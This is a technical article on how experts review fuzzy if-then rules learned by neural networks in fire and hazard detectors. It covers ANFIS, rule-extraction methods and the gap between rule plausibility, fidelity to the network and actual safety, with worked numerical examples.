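# Expert Review of Fuzzy Rules Learned by Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Detectors

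## Neuro-fuzzy detectors and the purpose of expert review

A neuro-fuzzy detector is an alarm device for fires, machine faults or similar hazards. It decides using if-then rules, such as "if smoke is high and carbon monoxide is high, then there is a fire", which a neural network has learned or adjusted from recorded data. The rules are fuzzy because a condition like "smoke is high" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Engineers have been combining neural networks with fuzzy rules since the 1980s, partly because people can read the resulting rules. A fire engineer can read four rules about smoke and carbon monoxide and object to one of them, but can do little with several hundred network weights.

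In expert review, people who know the hazard examine the learned rules before the detector goes into use. The value of their approval depends on some questions that are easy to skip, chiefly whether the installed detector runs on the rules they read.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A detector is safety-critical if its failure can lead to death, injury or serious damage. It uses sensor readings to signal whether a hazard is present, and it can fail either by staying silent when there is a hazard (a missed detection) or by sounding an alarm when there is none (a false alarm). False alarms are also dangerous, because people who hear a smoke alarm every time they make toast stop reacting to it or take the battery out, which leaves them unprotected in a real fire.

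The simplest fire detector compares one smoke reading with one threshold. Steam, dust and frying fat can raise that reading without a fire. A higher threshold prevents these false alarms but also makes the detector miss some fires in their early stages.

Rainer Siebel, an engineer in Duisburg, set out the underlying decision problem in the proceedings of the *12th International Conference on Automatic Fire Detection* (2001), held at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A given combination of sensor readings comes from a fire with probability q1 and from something harmless with probability q0 = 1 − q1. The alarm should sound when q1 times the loss from a missed detection exceeds q0 times the loss from a false alarm. If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of fire is above 1%. But nobody has these probabilities.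 The statistics behind them are, in Siebel's words, "neither known nor determinable", and engineers know least about the harmless situations.

One way to improve detection is to add a carbon monoxide (CO) sensor, since fires give off CO and steam does not. *Advanced Fire Detection Using Multi-Signature Alarm Algorithms*, by Gottuk, Peatross and colleagues, examines whether combining smoke and CO sensors could both reduce false alarms and raise sensitivity, using sources that ranged from smouldering wood to cooking fumes. With two sensors, an engineer can draw the boundary between "fire" and "no fire" by hand on graph paper. With four sensors and the recent history of each, the boundary is a surface in many dimensions, so developers use machine learning to find it.

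The same proceedings contain a decent measurement of the benefit. Rose-Pehrsson and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Research Laboratory, trained a network on 140 recorded patterns from two kinds of smoke sensor, plus carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide sensors. They then tested it on the Navy's fire research ship with 27 small fires and 12 nuisance sources. The network's output was a probability of fire, and the developers could set the threshold for sounding the alarm. At a threshold of 100%, the system gave no false alarms but caught only 60% of the fires. At 85%, it caught 78% and gave two false alarms, both triggered by a torch cutting steel. A pair of commercial smoke detectors on the same ship caught just as many fires but gave false alarms in nine of the 12 nuisance tests.

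Two against nine is a big difference, but it comes from only twelve nuisance tests, and part of it must be due to the two gas sensors, which the commercial pair did not have.

### Neural networks, fuzzy sets and fuzzy inference

A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds the results, subtracts a threshold, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A detector needs only one neuron in the last layer, and a designer can treat an output above 0.5 as an alarm.

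Training starts from small random weights. The developer supplies recorded readings, each with the right answer. For each reading, the training procedure compares the network's output with that answer and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of repetitions, the average error usually settles near a minimum, but in fire detection it does not reach zero because some harmless readings look just like those from some fires.

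Siebel gave a small example of how this affects legibility. An engineer can write a one-line rule that sounds the alarm if smoke exceeds one threshold, CO exceeds another, or their sum exceeds a third. A network that reproduces this rule needs four neurons and 13 weights. Real detectors need more of both, and Siebel wrote that "we do not know the classification rules after the training phase". He warned that a small average error can hide large errors on individual readings, and urged developers to examine each of those closely. He added that European test authorities insisted on understanding at least the main design rules of a detection algorithm. Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) also warned, in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, that an opaque model can give quite unreasonable answers far from its training data, where developers have no way to control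 it.

Fuzzy logic starts with words such as "low", "medium" and "high". An ordinary rule with a threshold of 4 puts smoke readings of 3.99 and 4.01 in different categories. A fuzzy set replaces this abrupt change with a gradual one. Its membership function gives the degree to which each measured value fits a word such as "high". A reading can be high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4 at once. These degrees measure how well each word fits a known reading, so they are not probabilities.

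A fuzzy rule has an "if" part, the antecedent, and a "then" part, the consequent. The rules together with their membership functions make up the rule base. To get from sensor readings to a decision, a procedure called fuzzy inference goes through four steps, which Marin-Perianu and Havinga, in *D-FLER*, describe for a network of wireless fire sensors:

1. The membership functions turn each reading into degrees for "low", "high" and so on.
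2. Each rule combines the degrees in its antecedent into one number, its firing strength, which measures how well the rule applies to this reading.
3. The consequents of all the rules go into a combined output, with more influence for rules that fire more strongly.
4. A last operation turns that combined output into a single ordinary number, on which the device can act.

When each consequent is already a number, the last two steps reduce to a weighted average. The rules can come from experts or from data, and the inference procedure is the same in either case.

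### The example detector

A small invented fire detector will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, a smoke reading s on an arbitrary scale and a CO concentration c in parts per million (ppm). Smoke is "high" to the degree

a = (s − 2)/4

and CO is "high" to the degree

b = (c − 20)/40,

where any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. So smoke starts to count as high at 2 and is fully high at 6, and the corresponding points for CO are 20 and 60 ppm. "Low" is one minus "high". AND is multiplication, a common choice for fuzzy rules. Four rules cover the combinations, and each has a score as its consequent. The output is the average of the scores, weighted by firing strength, and the alarm sounds at 0.5 or more.

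Suppose the sensors read s = 5 and c = 50. Then a = 3/4 = 0.75 and b = 30/40 = 0.75, so both "low" degrees are 0.25.

| Antecedent | Score | Firing strength | Score × strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke low AND CO low | 0 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0 |
| smoke high AND CO low | 0.3 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.05625 |
| smoke low AND CO high | 0.6 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 0.1125 |
| smoke high AND CO high | 1.0 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

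The firing strengths add up to 1 for every reading in this detector, so dividing by their sum changes nothing. The last column adds up to 0.73125, or about 0.731. This is above 0.5, so the alarm sounds.

Multiplying out the four rules gives a shorter formula for the same output, 0.3a + 0.6b + 0.1ab, which makes it easier to try other readings. In a steamy bathroom with s = 7 and c = 5, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 0.3 and the detector stays silent. It stays silent at any smoke reading as long as CO is at or below 20 ppm. The alarm sounds at about 31 ppm of CO when smoke is fully high, and at about 53 ppm when there is no smoke.

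Apart from the alarm threshold, this detector has eight parameters: the start and end points of the two slopes, and the four scores. In a neuro-fuzzy detector, training would adjust them much as it adjusts weights. If the reading above had come from a harmless source, a training step on the scores would lower the both-high rule's score the most, because that rule had the largest firing strength and so contributed most to the mistake.

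Detectors of this form exist, at least in the laboratory. Cleary and Ono, at the 2001 conference, combined photoelectric and ionization smoke sensors with a CO sensor. Each of the three inputs can be low, medium or high, which gives 27 rules, and the algorithm compares a weighted average with a threshold. They didn't use a neural network, but shaped the membership functions by hand, adjusting them until the algorithm worked as intended on recorded signals. Their rule base is close to the opposite of the example, since strong signals from both smoke sensors trigger the alarm even without CO, and CO without smoke never does.

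Each of the two rule bases makes sense on its own. Smoke without CO might well be steam, and CO without smoke might well be a faulty boiler, so someone has to decide which of these cases the detector is meant for.

### Verification, validation and what an expert can add

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a device meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right for the conditions in which the device will work.

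For the example detector, verification means checking that the chip returns 0.731 for the reading (5, 50), that it clips negative degrees to zero, and that it sounds the alarm at 0.5 as well as above it. These checks require no knowledge of fire, and a test program will do them faster and more reliably than a fire engineer. Validation covers questions like whether thick smoke with 20 ppm of CO can come from a real fire, which checking the chip can't answer.

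An expert who reads rules can therefore contribute to validation but has little to add to verification. *Detection and Elimination of a Potential Fire in Engine and Battery Compartments* (Dattathreya, Singh and Meitzler, 2012) is a good paper to practise on. It presents a fuzzy system for hybrid cars whose rules link temperature and moisture (a sign of leaking fluid) to the state of a fire sprayer. In the table for the engine compartment, when moisture is low, the sprayer stays in its initial state and the passengers get no warning, whether the temperature is high or low. A reader who has seen electrical fires might ask why a hot, dry engine compartment is treated the same as a cold one. The rules were assumptions made to explain the method, and no network learned them. Still, a reader can find this objection in about a minute in a table of nine cells, but would find it very hard to spot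 in a list of weights.

Expert review is of limited help in setting numerical thresholds. Whether "high CO" should begin at 20 or 35 ppm depends on the room, the ceiling height and what is burning. Experts may have an intuition about the right threshold, but finding it requires measurement.

Some judgements do not appear in the rules. In one of Cleary and Ono's tests, the nuisance source was cooking oil on a hotplate. An ordinary photoelectric detector sounded after 920 seconds. At about 1,000 seconds CO began to rise as the oil started to break down, and the fuzzy algorithm sounded at 1,435 seconds. Cleary and Ono counted the fuzzy alarm as correct because the nuisance had become a hazard by then. They may be right, but someone else might say that a pan of oil smoking for a quarter of an hour already deserved an alarm. The point at which a nuisance becomes a hazard is part of the specification,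 and a reviewer who sees only "if smoke is high and CO is low" cannot dispute it.

Learned detectors often have no written specification of the decision before training, only recordings labeled with the right answer. The learned rules are then the first written description of what the detector does, so reviewing them amounts to reviewing the specification after training. According to Duch and colleagues, reasoning with logical rules "may be validated by human inspection". Inspection does give a person the opportunity to object, but it does not complete the validation.

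### Plausible rules, faithful rules and safe detectors

The statement that experts have confirmed a detector's rules can mean that the rules are plausible, that they describe the network, or that the detector is safe. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an expert reading the rules provides evidence mainly about their plausibility.

Plausibility is how convincing the rules are to people. Research on explaining language software has kept it strictly separate from other properties. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes an explanation's plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is true to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for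 the program's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the program may be worse than any other combination. A fire engineer who approves sensible rules for a detector that does something else is in the same position as the judge.

The rules and the network are both functions, so one can measure how closely they agree. The usual measure is fidelity, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines as the proportion of test cases on which they give the same answer. A fidelity of 98% is an average over the readings in the test set, and the other 2% could consist entirely of smouldering fires. For a detector with two inputs, one can easily run the rules and the network on a fine grid of readings and see where their answers differ. Larger models can't be checked this easily. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness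 an open validation problem for language models, because researchers can only assess it through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

Even perfect fidelity to a network does not show that the extracted rules are safe. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents a method that turns a trained network into a list of ordinary, non-fuzzy rules. It reports that the list gives the same prediction as the network on every input, "and hence the same accuracy". If the network misses a certain kind of fire, the list will miss it too.

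The example detector shows that a device can be unsafe even when its rules are plausible and faithful. The detector runs directly on its rules, so they are faithful, and most readers would probably find all four plausible. But if thick smoke from a burning armchair reaches it with 25 ppm of CO, then a = 1 and b = 0.125, the output is 0.3875, and the alarm does not wake anyone. A fire laboratory would need to test whether real armchairs produce that combination.

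A rule may also look odd to every expert and still be right, because it captures a regularity in the training data that nobody had noticed. Removing it would make the detector worse, even though the rule base would seem more plausible.

### Which artefact the developer deploys

All of this depends on what the developer installs, which reviewers cannot tell from the rules alone. It may be the network, with the rules as a description of it; the extracted rules, with the network thrown away; or a single structure that is both a network and a rule base.

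When a neural network makes mistakes, rules extracted from it cannot achieve both perfect fidelity (agreement with the network) and perfect accuracy (the share of cases the rules get right). For example, if the network misses a smouldering fire in the test set, rules that reproduce the miss gain fidelity but lose accuracy, while rules that catch the fire gain accuracy but lose fidelity. Zhou argued that researchers had confused two tasks. Rule extraction *for* a neural network aims to explain the network, so only fidelity matters. Rule extraction *using* a neural network treats the network as a tool for building a good, readable classifier, which makes fidelity irrelevant.

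His distinction also applies to the review. If the network goes into the device, experts are reading a description of the network, and their approval applies to the device only as far as that description is accurate. If an expert changes 0.3 to 0.5 in the printed rules, the device does not change until somebody retrains the network or adds a safeguard around it. If the extracted rules go into the device, the same edit changes the product. However, test results for the network then no longer count as test results for the device, since the two may disagree on the readings that matter. Developers have to test the rules again in their final form.

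There is no gap between the network and the rules when both are a single structure. Duch and colleagues note that a fuzzy rule can be a node in a network, and that this type of network is formally equivalent to inference with fuzzy rules. *Method of fuzzy neural network for fire detection* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 1999) proposed such a detector, with a learning algorithm for the membership functions and the rules. The example detector is also of this type, since its eight numbers are both the weights and the rule base. This is the most favourable case for review, provided that experts see the numbers from after the last round of training. It also has a drawback, since Duch and colleagues describe the design of any rule-based system as a compromise between flexible decision borders and rules that people can understand.

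A detector's label is not enough to tell which case applies. Wang, Yan and Dou, also at the 2001 conference, built what they called a neural fuzzy system for smoke and heat. Its inputs are fuzzy ("big" and "small" for the level and trend of each signal), but its rules are in the weights of an ordinary network with layers of 8, 10 and 4 neurons. They trained it on twelve samples, each corresponding to one rule. On all seven standard European test fires, it gave the alarm sooner than a conventional detector at low sensitivity, in one case after 365 seconds against 624, and it did not raise an alarm for cigarette smoke. These results look good, but the training samples came from an analysis of the same standard fires. Although an expert could have read the twelve samples and judged whether each was sensible, there is no rule to read for how the network behaves between them.

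## How a trained network becomes a set of fuzzy rules

A developer can get fuzzy rules from a neural network by building the network out of rules, by analysing an ordinary trained network unit by unit, or by fitting rules to a network's outputs without examining its internals. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on extracting non-fuzzy rules, a problem that dates back to 1988. They call the unit-by-unit method "decompositional" and the method based on outputs "pedagogical".

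### Networks made of rules

The best-known network made of fuzzy rules is ANFIS, short for adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system. Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, designed it to learn from human rules and recorded data together. It has five layers, and the example detector fits into them, here with its reading of 5 for smoke and 50 ppm for CO:

1. Each unit in the first layer holds one membership function. The two "high" units return 0.75 and the two "low" units 0.25.
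2. Each unit in the second layer is one rule. It multiplies the degrees in its antecedent into a firing strength, which is 0.5625 for the rule with both signs high.
3. The third layer divides every firing strength by the sum of them all.
4. The fourth layer multiplies each result by the rule's consequent. In ANFIS the consequent can be a small formula in the readings, such as 0.1s + 0.01c + 0.2, which is much harder for an expert to judge than the example's constant scores.
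5. A single unit adds everything up and returns 0.731.

Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the membership functions fixed. The output is then a weighted sum of the scores, so least squares can find the scores that best fit all the recordings in one calculation. The second step keeps the scores fixed and shifts the start and end points of the membership functions slightly, in whichever direction reduces the error. If the reading above came from a harmless source, the output should have been 0, so this step raises all four start and end points, and the same reading counts as less high next time. The end point of "high smoke" moves three times as far as its start point because the reading lies closer to the end point.

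If training runs too long, the fuzzy system will fit chance features of the training data. MathWorks' *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, the documentation for a widely used software package, describes the usual precaution of keeping the membership functions from the point in training when error on separate validation data was lowest.

Some networks are structured like a rule base, but the extraction method must still choose which rules to print. The network in *Learning fuzzy rules and approximate reasoning in fuzzy neural networks* (Kasabov, 1996) has a layer with one node per rule, and training gives every condition a weighted connection to every rule. The extraction algorithm keeps the connections above a threshold. In Kasabov's example, a node has a weight of 8.3 on "x1 is A" and 1.2 on "x2 is B". With a threshold of 5 for conditions that can trigger a rule alone, the algorithm prints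 two rules: "if x1 is A and x2 is B, then C" and "if x1 is A, then C". In ordinary logic the second makes the first redundant, and neither rule shows that A counts about seven times as much as B. Kasabov acknowledged that extraction can lose information. The network and the simplified rules both classified every flower correctly on a selected test set of irises, which are easy to classify.

Fuzzy min-max networks use numeric ranges instead of words like "high". Each hidden unit stores a box defined by a smallest and a largest value for each sensor. A set of readings inside the box belongs to it fully, and the degree of membership falls with distance from the box. Training stretches boxes to take in new examples and shrinks them where boxes for "fire" and "no fire" overlap. Each box gives a rule such as "if smoke is between 4 and 6 and CO is between 35 and 60 ppm, then there is a fire". An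 expert can compare those numbers with measurements directly, but a network with a few hundred boxes is no easier to read than one with a few hundred weights.

### How "low" and "high" lose their meaning

After training, the adjusted membership function determines what "high" means. Harmless readings near the bottom of a slope raise its start point, and readings from fires near the top lower its end point. Both changes make the slope steeper, and a training step that is slightly too large can move the start point past the end point.

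Suppose "high CO" in the example detector now starts at 45 ppm and ends at 43. The formula for b becomes (c − 45)/(−2), which after clipping is 1 at 40 ppm and 0 at 50 ppm, so "CO is high" is fully true at 40 ppm and false at 50. Further shifting of the curve will rarely repair this, because only readings between 43 and 45 ppm, where the curve is not flat, can move it. Instead, the least-squares step compensates by giving low scores to the rules that mention high CO and high scores to the rules that mention low CO, and the detector works again. Its validation error can be very low even though its rule base includes "if smoke is high and CO is low, then there is a fire". An expert would delete that rule, which would make the detector stop catching fires.

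Milder damage is more likely. In many ANFIS networks, "low" and "high" are separate curves with their own parameters. Training can move these curves so close together that the two words mean nearly the same thing, or so far apart that some readings between them are neither low nor high.

Developers can prevent most of this with constraints. They can train the width of the slope and force it to stay positive, which keeps the end above the start. They can define "low" as one minus "high", as the example detector does, so that the two words always divide the range between them. They can also freeze the membership functions and train only the rules, as Kasabov's algorithm does by converting readings into degrees before the network receives them.

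A compromise is to let training move the curves within limits. In *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, Holena (2005) gave an example using brain-wave recordings, which specialists describe in terms of delta, theta, alpha and beta bands. He required the fuzzy set for each band to be exactly zero outside a fixed lower and upper frequency. Training could reshape the "alpha" set within its band but could not shift it to frequencies a neurophysiologist would call beta. For the fire detector, an equivalent constraint might require "high CO" to start between 15 and 40 ppm.

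Training under a constraint can't fit the training data better than the best fit without it, and the fit is often worse. The constraint is usually still worthwhile for a detector whose rules people will review, since the alternative is an accurate rule base whose English words don't have their usual meanings.

ANFIS adjusts the numbers in a fixed set of rules, but newer training methods can also change the rules themselves. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (Hostetter and Chi, 2025) describes a method that learns the numbers and the rules at the same time. A condition is normally either connected to a rule or not, and training that works by small shifts cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice. The method therefore stores an adjustable number for each possible connection. The network computes its answers using the yes-or-no choices these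 numbers imply, while training calculates corrections as if the choices were smooth. A rule can replace "smoke is high" with "smoke is medium" partway through training if that improves performance.

The method can also create new words. Hostetter and Chi want the network to satisfy ε-completeness, which means that for every reading, each sensor has at least one word that applies to a degree greater than a small number ε. When a reading doesn't meet this condition, the method adds a new word, a "vague" fuzzy set around that reading, and tries out connections between it and the rules. Adding sets too readily causes what they call membership thrashing, in which the rule base never stops changing, so they delay the additions.

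They tested the method on scenarios of the video game DOOM, with screen images as input, and report that the network learned to play them proficiently. This is good evidence that the training works on problems far larger than one with four sensors, but it doesn't show that people can read the resulting rules. They discuss a network with 2,056 rules in which a modified normalisation step sets all but about three firing strengths to exactly zero for any one input. A reviewer could follow a single decision in such a network, but would still have 2,056 rules to approve, some of them about fuzzy sets that no person has named.

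### Taking an ordinary network apart

Most networks are not made of rules, but a developer can try to translate each unit into rules separately. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, did this for ordinary, non-fuzzy rules. Their method looks for combinations of inputs that push a unit's weighted sum over its threshold regardless of the other inputs. In one of their examples, a unit A has equal positive weights from B, C and D and an equally large negative weight from E. The search returns four rules, which a single rule can replace: "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A".

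The number of combinations doubles with every input, so a unit with 40 inputs has about 1.1 trillion. Towell and Shavlik avoided the full search by grouping links with similar weights, replacing each weight with its group's average, dropping groups that never affect the result, and retraining the thresholds. Each step changes the network a little. They wrote that, short of copying a unit outright, "there is no way to limit the kinds of differences" between rules and network.

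They also assumed that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, and that a unit stands for the same concept after training as before. They found that the second assumption usually held in their networks, which started out as translations of human rules. It doesn't apply to a network that starts from random weights, because no concepts are assigned to its units before training.

The standard fuzzy operators make translating a network into fuzzy rules very computationally demanding, even though such rules should suit units that are only partly on. Holena found in 2005 that all the fuzzy extraction methods he surveyed depended on specially built networks. He then sketched an algorithm for ordinary networks and showed that its computational complexity is doubly exponential. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5.

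### The interactive-or

A less demanding translation had been available since 1997, though it required a new operator. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) wanted networks to "no longer be seen as black boxes", and their paper *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* showed that a common kind of network is equal to a fuzzy rule base.

Take a single unit with the two inputs of the fire detector, and suppose training has given it the output

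sigmoid(s + 0.1c − 7), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sum inside the brackets splits into a part about smoke, s − 3.5, and a part about CO, 0.1c − 3.5. The sigmoid of each part lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the degree to which smoke or CO is "high". Benítez and colleagues found the operator that joins these degrees back into the unit's output:

a * b = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b) + ab).

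This operator is called the interactive-or. For a reading of s = 5 and c = 45, the two parts are 1.5 and 1, so the degrees are sigmoid(1.5) = 0.818 and sigmoid(1) = 0.731. Their product is 0.598, and the product of their complements is (1 − 0.818)(1 − 0.731) = 0.049. The operator divides the first product by the sum of the two, which gives 0.598/0.647 = 0.924. The unit itself returns the same value, sigmoid(1.5 + 1) = sigmoid(2.5) = 0.924.

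The reason is easiest to see when degrees are converted to odds. A degree a corresponds to odds of a to 1 − a, so sigmoid(x) corresponds to odds of eˣ to 1. Adding two numbers inside the sigmoid therefore multiplies their odds, and the interactive-or does the same to the odds of the degrees it combines. In the example, odds of about 4.5 to 1 and 2.7 to 1 combine to about 12.2 to 1. The translation is exact for any number of inputs and for every reading.

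An expert will probably misread "smoke is high interactive-or CO is high" as some kind of OR. With degrees of 0.9 and 0.1, an OR gives at least 0.9 and an AND gives at most 0.1, but the interactive-or gives exactly 0.5. Two degrees above 0.5 combine into a degree higher than either, as 0.818 and 0.731 did, and two below 0.5 combine into a lower one, so 0.2 and 0.3 give about 0.1.

People reason this way when they weigh evidence for and against something. A fire engineer might accept that smoke makes a fire several times more likely and that the absence of CO makes it several times less likely. But this reading only works if the unit's output is the probability of a fire. In most networks the unit is in a hidden layer, and experts have no opinion on the odds that a hidden unit is active. The unit's output feeds other units through weights, and the consequent of the "rule" is one of those weights.

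The conditions are also less definite than they look. The −7 in the example must be divided between smoke and CO, and an equal split is only a convention. Giving −2 to smoke and −5 to CO leaves the unit unchanged, but for the reading above it lowers the degree of "CO is high" from 0.731 to 0.378 and raises the degree of "smoke is high" to 0.953. An expert could approve one version and reject the other, although both describe the same unit exactly.

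### Conditions that no reading can meet

To put the conditions into words, an extraction program can report the reading at which each degree reaches 0.9. Since sigmoid(2.2) is about 0.9, that reading for a unit with two inputs is (2.2 − T/2)/W, where W is the input's weight and T is the constant in the sum. The example unit has T = −7, so its conditions become "smoke is greater than about 5.7" and "CO is greater than about 57 ppm".

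Srinivasa and Owechko wanted readable rules for deciding whether to switch off a car's airbag, for instance because of a rear-facing infant seat. Their HRL Laboratories patent, *Fuzzy expert system for interpretable rule extraction from neural networks*, describes a problem with the formula: for an input that ranged from 0 to 140 during training, it could produce a condition like "greater than approximately 156". In several rules, every condition lay outside its input's range.

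A small weight is enough to cause this. With W = 0.01 and T/2 = 0.64, the limit is (2.2 − 0.64)/0.01 = 156. The condition's degree is already 0.65 when the input is 0 and rises to 0.88 when the input is 140, so it influences every decision even though it never reaches 0.9. A reviewer who saw the limit of 156 would naturally but mistakenly conclude that the condition is never true and has no effect.

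The patent's correction first tunes the gain, which is the steepness of the sigmoid. The developer trains the network with gains from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, keeps the gain with the lowest validation error, and repeats the search around it in steps of 0.01. The developer then tunes the constants in a similar way. Finally, a pruning step deletes every condition that still lies outside its input's range.

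Pruning must be the step that guarantees sensible conditions, because the gain cannot. A gain of 0.5 with a weight of 2 has the same effect as a gain of 1 with a weight of 1, so the gain can only influence where training ends up, and the search selects it for low error, whether or not the conditions are in range. Pruning also means that the rules no longer match the network exactly. In the calculation above, the deleted input could add as much as 1.4 to the sum, enough to move a unit's output from 0.5 to 0.80.

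Srinivasa and Owechko tested their method on data from an infrared sensor in a real car, with 20 distances and 20 signal strengths as inputs. It produced as many rules as the 1997 method, but each rule had half as many conditions, and the rules predicted the test data more accurately. The deleted conditions may therefore have reduced accuracy on balance. The pruned rules classify better than the unpruned ones, but this does not mean they describe the network better.

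*Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules* (Castro, Mantas and Benítez, 2002) extended the 1997 method so that its rules fit the range of each input and still express the network's behaviour exactly.

### Networks that training turns into formulas

An exact translation of a network into fuzzy logic usually requires an unfamiliar operator or a very long formula. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) translates networks that use a common activation function, the rectified linear unit. Because weights can exceed 1 but truth values cannot, the translation scales everything down and rebuilds ordinary arithmetic inside the interval from 0 to 1. It multiplies a truth value by 50 by adding a formula to itself 50 times. Hostetter and Chi, reviewing exact transformations in general, judged them "more theoretically insightful than practical", because the number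 of rules can grow exponentially or the rules can use unfamiliar operators.

Restricting the network makes the translation shorter. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) proves that in a network whose signals are all either on or off, a hidden neuron switches on exactly when at least a certain number of conditions from a fixed list hold. Towell and Shavlik had to approximate this "3 of 4" form. The rule is short only in this form, since writing out "at least 10 of these 20 conditions" with AND takes 184,756 separate rules.

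Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, restricts the network in a different way and keeps gradual truth values. Łukasiewicz logic is a fuzzy logic in which "x AND y" is max(0, x + y − 1) and "x OR y" is min(1, x + y). A neuron computes one of these operators exactly under three conditions:

- Every weight is −1, 0 or +1. A weight of −1 puts a NOT in front of the input.
- The activation function leaves values between 0 and 1 alone and clips the rest, instead of bending them into an S-shape.
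- The constant in the sum has one of two values. With p positive and n negative weights, the neuron is an AND if the constant is 1 − p, and an OR if it is n.

If smoke and CO are both "high" to degree 0.75 and both weights are positive, a constant of −1 gives 0.5, which is the Łukasiewicz AND, and a constant of 0 gives 1, which is the OR. With three positive weights, a constant of −2 gives an AND and 0 gives an OR, but −1 gives something between the two, which for on-off inputs means "at least two of the three". Whole-number weights therefore don't guarantee that a neuron is an AND or an OR. When it is neither, a rewriting procedure splits it into two-input neurons and keeps the closest match, which may be only an approximation.

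Ordinary training does not produce whole-number weights, so Leandro compared three methods that push the weights toward whole numbers. The first uses Levenberg–Marquardt, a fast second-order method, in a network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. The second, straight-through estimation, rounds the weights whenever the network computes an answer but corrects the unrounded values. The third, the proximal method, penalizes weights that are large or fractional. The straight-through and proximal methods always reached whole numbers. The table shows mean accuracies over ten runs, and its last column shows how many Levenberg–Marquardt runs reached whole numbers.

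| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt with shortcuts | Straight-through | Proximal | Whole-number runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

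These results are weak. On every data set except MONK-1, the proximal networks collapsed and gave the same answer for every case, so the proximal column shows the score a detector gets without using its inputs. For heart disease, the best mean is 0.7 points above that score. The breast cancer figure for Levenberg–Marquardt comes from networks that were never converted into formulas.

Leandro proves that a neuron where a shortcut rejoins the network is an exact AND or OR when its constant is −1 or 0, whatever the weights in the layer beside it. But one of the neuron's two inputs is the output of that layer, so a rule such as "X AND smoke is high" is of little use to a reviewer if X has no readable meaning.

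By Leandro's count, only one formula in all the experiments was exact without any rewriting. It came from a single run on MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and it amounts to "the body does not have a certain shape and the jacket does not have a certain colour". It classified 97.2% of the 432 test robots correctly. The true rule, given by Thrun and colleagues when they published the MONK problems in 1991, has a second clause that also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword. Exactly 12 of the 432 robots need that clause, which is 2.8%, the same as the formula's error rate. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data and considers the true rule found, but Thrun and colleagues put noise only in the training examples. Since the formula matches the network exactly, the network itself failed to learn the second clause.

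The paper's other main example is a heart disease formula that uses five of 22 features, with a reported accuracy of 85.0% and 21 of 24 patients detected. It comes from a proximal run that can't be one of the ten in the table, because those all scored 60.0%. It is therefore hard to know how often the method produces such a formula.

Leandro argues that experts could audit a clinical rule of this kind from the formula alone. They would first have to get used to the Łukasiewicz AND, which for three conditions adds their degrees of truth and subtracts 2, with a minimum of 0. If each condition is true to degree 0.66, the sum is 1.98, so the AND is completely false even though each condition is fairly true. A fire engineer who reads "smoke is high and CO is high and the temperature is high" would expect some alarm when all three are fairly high.

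### Fitting rules from outside

The remaining method treats the network as a black box. The developer chooses a set of readings, records the network's output for each, and fits a rule base to those outputs as if they were measurements. This works for any network, however deep, and the developer can choose familiar operators and membership functions in advance, but the resulting rules nearly always only approximate the network.

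The unit from before, sigmoid(s + 0.1c − 7), can serve as the closed network, with an alarm when its output is 0.5 or more. The rules will use the example detector's words, so smoke is fully low at 2 and fully high at 6, and CO is fully low at 20 ppm and fully high at 60 ppm. At each of the four combinations of these values, only one rule fires, so that rule's score can be the network's output there. The scores are 0.05 when both are low, 0.73 when only one is high, and 0.99 when both are high.

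For readings spread evenly between those limits, the rules and the network agree on 97.6% of alarm decisions. The other 2.4% all lie near the edges, where one sign is clearly stronger than the other, and in each case the rules trigger the alarm and the network does not. For instance, with smoke at 4.8 and CO at 20 ppm, the network returns 0.45 and the rules return 0.53. Steam from a shower could produce such a reading. If the developer had compared them only on readings with little smoke and little CO, the agreement would have been 100%.

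### Fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and stability

The 97.6% is the fidelity of the fitted rules, not their accuracy. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list both among the standard measures of extracted rules, along with comprehensibility and what they call consistency, or more plainly stability, which is how well the rules agree when the developer trains the network again.

Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting rules and the conditions in each. This count is easy to compute but leaves out a lot. For example, the rule base with the inverted meaning of "high CO" has four rules with two conditions each, the same as the sound one.

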